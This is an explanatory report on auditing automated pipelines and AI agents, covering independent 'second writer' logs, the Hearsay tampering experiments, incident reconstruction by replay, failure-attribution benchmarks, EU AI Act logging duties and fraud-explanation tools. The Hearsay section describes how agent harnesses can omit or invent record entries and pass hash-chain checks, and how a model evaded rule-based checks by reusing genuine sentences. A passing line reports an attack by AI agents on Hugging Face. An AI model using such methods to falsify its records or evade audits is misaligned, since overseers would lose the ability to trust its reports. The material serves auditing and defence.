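Zhao also proves that the agent's own log can never support the claim by itself. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. Now suppose it also sent a third without approval and didn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first, so any rule that returned "supported" from that log would be wrong in the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries would also be identical.

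The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Both assumptions can fail in real systems. Zhao made up the email case as a teaching example and hasn't tested whether the method helps auditors reach better verdicts.

A bank could use the same method for an agent that releases held payments. The bank might claim that an employee approved every release above €10,000 in March, for that exact amount and recipient, before the money left. It could compare the agent's log with the approval server's log and the payment network's record. If the network shows 2,000 releases and a complete approval log covers only 1,997, the records contradict the claim. If all 2,000 match, the bank still has to check transfers between its own customers, because those may never reach the network.

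### The Hearsay experiments

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders can check the records that a coding agent's own software writes. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, carries out the language model's requests and records what happened.

The researchers first had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote about itself, and the other 13 had no such log. A model from another vendor also found none, but the people who rechecked a sample of the wider audit didn't examine this result.

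They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs the record left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain check.

Some harnesses left out information even when nobody had modified them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19. The researchers checked 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

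Next they tested whether careful readers could do better than the hash chain. Three language models read the records and correctly identified the fault that the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. Given only the final code, the models identified it in at most 17 per cent, so the records were clearly useful. But the models overestimated the share of quoted passages that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

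To see whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made one change in each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. They refined the changes until a strong model given both versions side by side could pick out the altered one no better than chance. Readers then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
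| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Claude was slightly better at telling altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half the alterations. If one record in 100 had been altered, only about 9 per cent of the records Claude flagged would have been altered, and about 2 per cent of those Gemini flagged. Fraud teams' queues fill with false alerts for the same reason, since fraud is also rare.

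The researchers got much better results with a second writer, a component outside the audited system's control that independently records the same events. They logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then used fixed rules to compare this ledger with the harness's record. The harness had left out anything that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten anything that appeared only in its own record.

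In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs and used three harnesses with GPT-5.5, a model from a third vendor. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing entries in 15 of the clean records, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped those calls. By the 3/n rule used earlier for samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6 per cent.

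An earlier test suggests how much tuning a firm might need to get so few false alarms. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Adding further exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading those records, reduced the false alarms to one.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the rules would not catch. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A payment system could have the same weakness if it accepted one genuine payment as proof of two entries. Counting each genuine sentence only once blocked the reused sentences, but caused false alarms on two of 21 clean records from one harness.

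A harness could defeat a log of conversations by giving the model the same false information that it puts in its own record. To test this, the researchers made a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its record. The ledger of processes revealed the false reports in all 11 runs in which tests failed, because it contained the test program's result code. A second writer is therefore most useful at the point where an action takes effect.

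The experiments covered only five harnesses and 14 short coding tasks in a sandbox, so the detection rates may not apply to systems that handle payments or parcels. The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the sandbox didn't tamper with the ledger. They could check this for one set of runs, where the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. The ledger needed a modest amount of storage, 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, although the version they stored took 2.78 times as much.

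### Finding a second writer for a pipeline

Payment companies often already have a second log to check against, because several firms handle each payment. A bank can compare its log with the card network's, payment by payment. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because a missing payment and an invented one can cancel out. The network has no record of payments that the gateway blocked before sending, so a merchant needs its own list of submitted orders to check those.

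A parcel carrier can compare its delivery records with the receiving warehouse's scans. If the warehouse simply imports the carrier's data, both records will contain the same mistakes. For home deliveries, the only independent account may be the customer's complaint that nothing arrived.

Social platforms are harder to check. They write the entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions themselves, so it isn't an independent record. Users' copies of removal notices would provide independent evidence of some decisions, and researchers could collect more by posting from test accounts. Neither would show how often a platform lowered a post's ranking without telling the user.

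Operators also have to decide what happens when the second writer fails. At one company in the STELLA workshop, a logging fault made staff's commands hang. A bank might reasonably stop releasing large held payments until the second writer is working again. It could let ordinary card payments continue and note which period has no second record.

### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by its provider and by the organisations that use it. According to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, so firms have to work that out from the system's purpose and risks. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents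 only for remote biometric identification, such as when each use began and ended, and who verified the results.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of their documentation under financial services law. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems, according to *Record-Keeping*, unfinished compliance notes from the company Bauer Group.

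The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says that systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

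Many of the systems described so far appear to fall outside these duties. Annex III covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't list ordinary route planning or content moderation, which the Digital Services Act regulates separately. But software that allocates work according to people's individual behaviour or traits counts as high-risk, so a program that assigns drivers' rounds based on how fast each one works might qualify.

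Two draft standards add detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the Act. According to VDE's summary, the international draft includes logging of human interventions, errors, retries and fallbacks. It doesn't prescribe a format, so two companies that follow it may still struggle to combine their traces.

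At the end of September 2026, neither standard was final. Zhao lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, at its current stage since 28 August, and prEN 18229-1 as under approval. CEN and CENELEC had sent prEN 18229-1 out for comment in May (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). To speed up work on AI standards, they had already decided that a draft could skip the final vote if this consultation had a positive outcome (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They would then address comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

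After the European standard is published, the European Commission must still review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 12 doesn't say who should write the logs, so a firm could apparently comply with a log written only by its own system. Zhao wants guidance to require a named second writer for every class of consequential action.

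## Reconstructing an incident from the records

After an incident, investigators use stored records to work out what happened and which part of the pipeline caused it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used preserved agent records to reconstruct the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Most incidents are smaller. Suppose a parcel carrier promises next-day delivery, and on Wednesday morning its drivers on the Isle of Wight report 240 parcels for streets that don't exist there. All the parcels come from one online shop and were meant for customers in Newport, Wales. The carrier's software sent them to the island's main town, which is also called Newport.

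### Building the timeline

Investigators first set the time window to examine. The drivers' reports began at 09:40 on Wednesday, but depot scans show that the first misrouted parcel arrived at 17:52 on Tuesday. The window should start even earlier, to include the latest changes to the components that handled the parcels. At Cloudflare, investigators who started from the first error pages would have missed the change to database permissions 23 minutes earlier. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 depended on a change made in July.

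Investigators then join the records from all the components by case identifier. If staff replaced a damaged label, the parcel may have two identifiers, and someone has to link them. Investigators keep parcels with missing records on the list, because a missing record may help explain the incident. In this example, 236 of the 240 parcels have a record from every component, and four have none from the address check. The following timeline comes from the joined records of one parcel.

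| Time | Component | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 18:04:10 | Label reader | Reads a street and "Newport", but the postcode is smudged |
| Tuesday 18:04:11 | Address lookup | Adds the postcode PO30, for Newport on the Isle of Wight |
| Tuesday 18:04:16 | Address check | Gets no reply from the shop's order system and passes the parcel |
| Tuesday 18:20 | Sorting software | Assigns the parcel to the Portsmouth lorry |
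| Tuesday 21:00 | Depot gate | The lorry leaves |
| Wednesday 09:40 | Driver's app | The driver reports that the street doesn't exist |

If each machine's clock can be a second fast or slow, timestamps alone can't establish the order of two events recorded less than two seconds apart on different machines, such as the label reading and the address lookup here. Investigators can still tell which came first if the lookup's record includes the text that the label reader produced.

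The next step is to list possible causes. The shop's order system stopped responding at 17:30, and the carrier installed a new version of the address lookup at 17:50, two minutes before the first misrouted parcel. Parcels that went to the right town can help narrow the list. Sixty parcels with smudged postcodes came through after the order system recovered at 20:10, and all of them went to Wales, which makes the missing responses look like the cause. But another 30 came through between 17:30 and 17:50, when the order system was not responding and the old lookup was still in place, and they went to Wales too, which points to the new lookup.

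### The visible error and the decisive step

The first visible error was the driver's report, more than 15 hours after the mistake. The address lookup introduced the mistake, but the carrier's address check is meant to catch such mistakes by comparing each address with the sender's order. The pipeline could still have corrected the address until the check passed the parcel. The check is therefore both the decisive step, where the failure became unavoidable, and the responsible component.

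This follows the definition used for AI agents in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Formally, the decisive step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Taken literally, that would put it at 21:00, since a loader might have noticed the wrong town at any time before the lorry left. The paper avoids this by counting a later component's failure to catch a mistake as the decisive step only if that component had the job of catching it. No loader had that job, so a loader's failure to notice the wrong town doesn't count.

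Other researchers would blame the address lookup. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned it into a success. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody later repaired. Both definitions are reasonable, but a carrier that switches between them will produce incident reports that contradict each other. Whichever definition it uses, the carrier should probably repair both components.

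The responsible component may also have worked as configured. If someone set the address check to pass any parcel after five seconds without a reply, the investigators need to find the owner of that setting, who should be listed in the decision map.

In an AI agent's work, too, the decisive step can come well before the visible error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. The decisive step was step 16, when another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. The error became visible only at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

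### Testing a suspected cause by replay

An operator can't tell which candidate caused the failure just by reading the timeline. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished record can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it, and cites a study of 150 agent records in which verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

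To test a suspected step, engineers restore the pipeline to its state just before that step, disconnect the commands that would move real parcels, change one thing and let the rest run. Suppose that in one replay they restore the old version of the address lookup, and all 240 parcels are correctly sent to Wales. In another, they keep the new version but give the address check the shop's order data, and the check catches every mistake. Correcting either component prevents the failure, so both contributed, and which one counts as the decisive step depends on how that term is defined.

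If two faults are each enough to cause a failure, correcting only one won't prevent it, so engineers have to test the corrections together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility among interacting steps, though its tests used synthetic cases with known answers.

Unlike fixed rules, which give the same result each time, a language model may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much this matters in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents paid refunds and recorded damaged stock. They collected 62 failures that had recurred in repeated attempts, then asked 13 recent models to choose a step in each failure and propose one replacement action. They tested each proposal five times, restoring the state before that step, executing the new action and letting the original agent continue.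 As a control, they did the same with the agent's original action.

As a control, the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, and the agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Without this control, an investigator could have credited a useless correction with those successes, so the researchers subtracted the control's success rate from the correction's. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired.

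In one failure, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models proposed a new email, and with each of these corrections the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. With that correction the agent failed all five attempts, compared with three successes out of five in the control, so the correction seems to have made the agent's performance worse.

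Five attempts are few, however. Claude Fable 5.1's proposed correction, looking up an order at an earlier step, led to three successes against none in the control. If the correction had no effect, all three successes would still fall among the corrected runs by chance one time in 12. An operator should run more attempts before blaming a component on this kind of evidence.

### Whether the replay matches the original

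A replay is useful only if it starts from the same state as the original run, which is hard to verify. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They counted a replay as a match if its printed output, database changes and test results agreed with the original in two attempts. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched, and 68 matched when they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

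Most of the 26 additional matches had failed earlier only because the printed text differed, for example in the expiry time of a login. In 24 runs with this kind of difference, the database changes and test results still agreed with the original. In four other runs, the output and test results matched but the stored data differed.

Replays with matching data could still behave differently. In one case, two replays passed every check but held different login tokens, the codes that prove an app's user has signed in. Logging out cancelled an earlier token in one replay but not in the other, so an attempt to add a playlist with that token failed in the first and succeeded in the second. An investigator testing a correction there could have got a different result depending on the replay they used. Investigators should therefore list what they compared before they describe a replay as faithful.

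### How often AI tools find the faulty step

Tracing failures by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures of AI agents in the Who&When dataset, and three experts spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, identifying the agent and step responsible. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. When the researchers gave the task to language models in 2025, the highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for the exact step.

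Those models were given each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench* that a low score alone doesn't show whether the records or the method are at fault. Chen and colleagues had separated these two causes by changing the records while keeping the method the same. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three agent systems, with each component's inputs, outputs and settings.

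| What the AI tool had | Responsible component found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full records helped much more than replay did. The tool also had the correct answer to each task, which an operator often won't. Without the answer, the scores with full records fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. The tool found 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent in the first third, probably because early planning mistakes had no visible effect until much later.

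Later methods have done better. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small model and its software together. The adapted model beat the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro by 14 points at finding the responsible component on TraceElephant. Deng and colleagues have a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace the suspicious steps through that map. The next table shows their best results and those on LongRCA Bench, a set of longer failures.

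| Benchmark | Failures | Average steps | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text | 300, with planted errors | 7.5 in the full dataset | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When | 184, natural | 22.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural | 156.3 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Finding a single planted error in a short run is close to solved. On Who&When Pro, one method came within three steps of the error 95 per cent of the time. Natural failures in long runs are still hard to locate. On LongRCA Bench, the best method came within five steps only 37 per cent of the time. Always naming the most common role in each group of tasks would have identified the responsible role in about 40 per cent of cases. The two datasets differ in their tasks, models and definitions as well as in length.

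Human disagreement makes the low scores harder to interpret. When two people independently examined the same failure for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and 38.1 per cent of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but some answers marked wrong may still be defensible.

High scores can also mislead. On two sets of airline and retail tasks, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 88 and 96 per cent of the time. This shortcut did much worse when a correction had to repair the failure. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

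A tool has fewer steps to search in a payment or parcel pipeline with five fixed steps than in an agent's run of 150, but a random guess would also be right 20 per cent of the time. None of these benchmarks tests such pipelines. For now, it seems sensible to use AI tools to suggest which steps may have caused an incident, and to replay those steps before concluding that any of them did.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

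Investigators also have to show which record supports each conclusion. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they read the logs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agents had to cite the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record.

In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained an account number and then sent money to that account, citing "in-3". The table shows that "in-3" is the bill. Without the table, a reader can establish that the bill contained the account number, but not that the agent cited the bill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named the bill as the cited source both with and without the table, but the records supported that answer only when the table was included.

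The two readers, Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Luna, needed the table in 28 of the 64 cases. Without it, Sonnet made unsupported claims about the source in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those claims happened to be right. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, and 12 happened to be right.

The researchers could calculate Sonnet's success rate of 22 in 26 only because they had the missing table. An investigator without the table couldn't tell the 22 correct claims from the four wrong ones, and would have to report them all with the same confidence. Asking a second model wouldn't solve this. In 11 cases the two models gave the same correct answer without supporting evidence, and they could agree on a wrong answer in the same way.

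With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. Both still made 15 mistakes across all 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made none, with or without the table, because it declined to answer when a link was missing. Investigators could therefore leave such links to fixed rules and use language models to search for candidates.

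Even a supported answer in this study shows only which record the agent cited, and the agent may have chosen the account for another reason. The 64 cases came from 13 banking tasks, so the error rates could be quite different in a real bank.

### What no replay recovers

Replay can't restore an event that nobody recorded, such as the requests that the SWE-agent harness dropped in the *Hearsay* experiments. Some records also survive for only a short time. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, by comparing copies of a computer's disk before and after each of its actions. They found its conversations, tool calls, scheduled tasks and earlier settings in one folder, but OpenClaw wrote its running logs to a separate temporary folder. Investigators should copy such a folder before anyone restarts the machine,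 because a restart can erase it.

A supplier may have replaced the model since the incident. If a bank wants to know why fraud model 7.2 gave a payment a score of 81 in March, running version 7.3 in September shows only how the new model would score it. The bank may have logged the old score, but it can't test how the old model would have scored the payment if the missing country had been filled in. The bank could ask its supplier to keep old versions available for as long as customers can dispute payments, or at least for as long as the bank keeps its logs.

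Even the original model may not repeat its output. Gruber and Hilgert note that when a language model chooses the actions, the same input can leave different traces. Yun and colleagues used the settings that usually make a model's answers most repeatable, but warn that these don't guarantee identical output from a model that another company runs.

If a label reader makes the same mistake in three of 100 reruns, the reruns show that it can make the mistake and roughly how often. Only a record of its original output can show that it made the mistake on Tuesday. Even if it makes no mistakes in 100 reruns, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule used earlier for samples.

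Reconstruction is also limited by data that other firms hold. A bank can replay a card network's recorded score, but if it changes the payment to test a correction, it has no score for the new version. The network would have to run its model again, using the account history as it was that day. The carrier can fill in its missing replies more easily, because the shop can look up the 240 orders and supply the correct postcodes.

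The carrier's investigators should distinguish in their report between what the records establish and what the replay supports. The records establish that the new lookup chose the wrong town for 236 parcels and that the address check then passed each one without a reply. The replay supports the conclusion that correcting either component would have sent those parcels to Wales.

The same explanation is likely but unconfirmed for the other four parcels, because the address check left no record of them. It may have passed them without a reply, or it may never have received them. The investigators should state in the report that the record is missing instead of adding the four to the total. The carrier's logs also don't show why the order system stopped responding. The shop may have logs that explain it, and the carrier should ask for them before the shop deletes them.

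## Explaining a single automated decision

A customer whose card payment failed usually wants to know why the bank declined that one payment, which is a narrower question than an incident investigator's. The log may show that a fraud model gave the payment a score of 0.60, and a replay may reproduce the score, but neither shows which facts about the payment raised it. Explanation tools are meant to identify those facts.

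### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its input features. Suppose a fraud model's only inputs are whether the customer has used the device before and whether the merchant is foreign. It gives the four possible kinds of payment these scores.

| Device | Merchant | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Domestic | 0.02 |
| New | Domestic | 0.10 |
| Known | Foreign | 0.12 |
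| New | Foreign | 0.60 |

The customer used a new device to pay a foreign merchant, which raised the score from the baseline of 0.02 to 0.60. The device's share of this 0.58 increase depends on the order in which the features enter the calculation. The device adds 0.08 if it comes first (from 0.02 to 0.10) but 0.48 if it comes after the merchant (from 0.12 to 0.60).

The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. The device gets (0.08 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.28 and the merchant gets (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30, which together make exactly 0.58. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For d features, the value of feature i is

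φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

A model with d features has 2ᵈ sets of features to evaluate. With 500 features, explaining the decision on one payment would take about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ scores, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. The best-known tools for this belong to the SHAP family. One of them, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values faster.

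Shapley values are easy to misread. A clerk who sees "new device: 0.28" may assume that a known device would have brought the score down to 0.32, but the score would have been 0.12. Most of the rise (0.40) happens only when both features are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. A model that always added 0.28 for a new device and 0.30 for a foreign merchant would produce the same explanation, although it would score a new device at a domestic merchant 0.30 instead of 0.10.

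### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the bank declines payments that score 0.50 or more. The payment would have been approved if it had come from a known device, which would have lowered the score to 0.12, or gone to a domestic merchant, which would have lowered it to 0.10. Customers can probably use this more easily than a list of contributions, because they can try again from their usual phone, but a thief could learn the same thing from it.

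Suppose the bank's threshold was 0.70 until last night. The same payment would have gone through yesterday, so the change in threshold caused today's decline. The Shapley values are 0.28 and 0.30 on both days. The counterfactual is correct for today's threshold, but it leaves the customer believing the device or the merchant was the problem. The decision record should contain the threshold that applied, but staff would still have to compare it with an older record to notice the change.

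An engineer could include the threshold by explaining the decision instead of the score. The value is then 1 if the bank declines the payment and 0 if it approves it, and the three factors are the new device, the foreign merchant and the new threshold. The bank declines only when all three are present, so each gets a Shapley value of one third. These values explain why the bank declined this payment when it would have approved an ordinary one yesterday. If the customer made an identical payment yesterday and wants to know what changed, the new threshold alone explains the difference. Whoever handles the complaint has to decide which question to answer, because the calculation doesn't determine that.

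### Explaining several models and rules

In a pipeline, an explanation of one model's score may explain little about the outcome. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the system of a large online shop, in which a model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approved orders that scored under 500, which were 82.1 per cent of the total, and rejected those above 617, which were 3.2 per cent. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, as well as some outside that range that the shop's own rules sent to them. These exceptions made up 6.2 per cent of the transactions in the data. If a rule sent an order that scored 300 to review, an attribution of its score wouldn't explain why it was there.

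A bank's model may also use a score from the card network. The bank's explanation tool might then report that the network score contributed 0.35, without showing which facts produced that score. Only the network can explain its own score. Even if it sent a breakdown, the bank could divide the 0.35 in the same proportions only if its model responded linearly to the network score. If the model ignored network scores below 80 and reacted sharply above that, a feature that added five points to the network score could determine the bank's result by moving the score past 80.

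Several reasons may each be enough to stop a payment. Suppose the bank also has a rule that declines any payment above €500 to a merchant that opened less than a week ago, and the customer's payment breaks it. The fraud model's counterfactual still gives using a known device as the remedy. The customer finds the old phone, tries again and gets another decline. If the fraud model runs first and stops the payment, the log won't show that the rule would have stopped it too.

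Engineers can test a counterfactual by changing the payment and running it through a copy of the whole pipeline, as they do when they replay an incident. This would expose the rule about new merchants, but not a similar rule at another company, because the copy doesn't include that company's systems.

### Why explanation tools disagree

Even for a single model, the reasons given for a decision depend on the tool, and the two-feature example already has three defensible answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The paper argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods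 calculate different quantities.

| What the method measures | New device | Foreign merchant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise when the feature is added to an ordinary payment | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The Shapley value | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| The fall when the feature is removed from this payment | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The totals differ because the first method leaves out the 0.40 that arises only from the combination, while the last counts it twice. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to how they treat combinations and how they represent a missing feature. A device is either new or known, but a payment always has some amount, so the tool has to compare it with another amount.

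Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the score for every €100, and a customer spends €1,000 at a jeweller's. Compared with a payment of zero, the amount contributes 0.40. Compared with the bank's average payment of €750, it contributes 0.10. Compared with an average of €1,100 at this jeweller, it contributes −0.04. Although all three figures are calculated correctly, the amount can appear as the main reason for a decline, a minor reason, or a point in the customer's favour.

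That choice also makes manipulation possible. A bank could try several comparisons and publish the one that made a feature look least important. As Amarasinghe and colleagues note, Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that misleading explanations could persuade users to trust biased models. Operators can make this harder by fixing the method and the comparison group before anyone asks for an explanation, and by storing both with the result.

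The need for speed creates another source of error. Payment systems need explanations within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict Shapley values. On average, its top feature matched that of the slower calculation in 53 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on which of eight versions of the Shapley value it predicted. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) suggested using a fast tool called LIME during payments and the more reliable SHAP for later compliance work. An analyst and a regulator could then receive different reasons for the same declined payment.

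The reasons given for a decision can also change when a firm replaces one accurate model with another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of cases. Explanations from models of the same type mostly agreed, but those from models built from decision trees often disagreed with those from linear models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. In one illustration, the main reason for a defendant's high risk score was prior convictions in a tree model and age in a linear one.

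This is a single-author preprint, and "the same predictions" means the same yes-or-no answers. Two models can decline the same payment with quite different scores, which makes it less surprising that their reasons differ. The finding still matters to a bank that has to write to customers. A bank that replaced a linear model with a tree model might decline the same payments but give a third of those customers different reasons and different advice on how to avoid another decline.

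An explanation can also describe a model correctly when the model relies on a misleading sign of fraud. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) used a public set of 6.4 million simulated payments. In 99.45 per cent of the frauds, the sender's balance fell by almost exactly the amount of the payment, compared with 21.3 per cent of the honest payments. This was probably a quirk of the simulator, but a model that used the sender's balance reached an almost perfect average precision of 0.998. A correct explanation of that model would have included the balance as a main reason, which would have been useless to a customer but a valuable warning to an engineer.

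### Experiments with fraud analysts

In one test, explanations did not clearly improve the decisions of fraud analysts, who handle the cases in which the model is uncertain. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues tested three professional analysts on real payments from an online shop. The analysts were correct 62 per cent of the time with only the payment data, 51 per cent when they also had the model's score, and between 57 and 60 per cent when one of three kinds of explanation was added to the score. The improvement from adding explanations could have been chance. Half the payments in the test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see.

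Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15 per cent of payments, its actual share, and analysts could pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured how much money the shop would lose through wrong decisions, because missing a fraud costs more than refusing an honest order. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. In two conditions, the explanations were fake and listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

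| What the analysts had | Average seconds | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and model score | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
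| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The model's score made the analysts faster, mainly because they passed fewer payments to a senior colleague, and each referral counted as ten extra minutes. Real explanations slowed them down again without measurably improving their decisions, and fake explanations worked about as well as the real ones. Analysts caught 38 per cent of the fraud with explanations, down from 49 per cent with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference has a margin of error of about 16 points and could be chance. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times.

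The analysts did feel more confident with explanations. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions when they had only the score, and 36 per cent when they also had LIME's reasons. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. Others wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier payments.

In a much larger study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which contained real payments. Each review included one of the eight versions of the Shapley value or no explanation, in random order and on otherwise identical screens. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy.

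Three versions clearly increased confidence. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 1.58, which would raise the share of decisions participants felt strongly confident about from 50 per cent without an explanation to roughly 61 per cent with one. That version's odds ratio for accuracy was 0.99, but the estimate is also consistent with a modest benefit or harm. If participants were right 80 per cent of the time without explanations, they could be right anywhere from about 73 to 85 per cent of the time with them.

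Technical quality scores didn't identify the explanations people found clear. The version that scored best on one standard test of whether an explanation reflects the model was also the one participants most often called confusing. A firm that picks a tool by such scores could end up with explanations its analysts don't understand.

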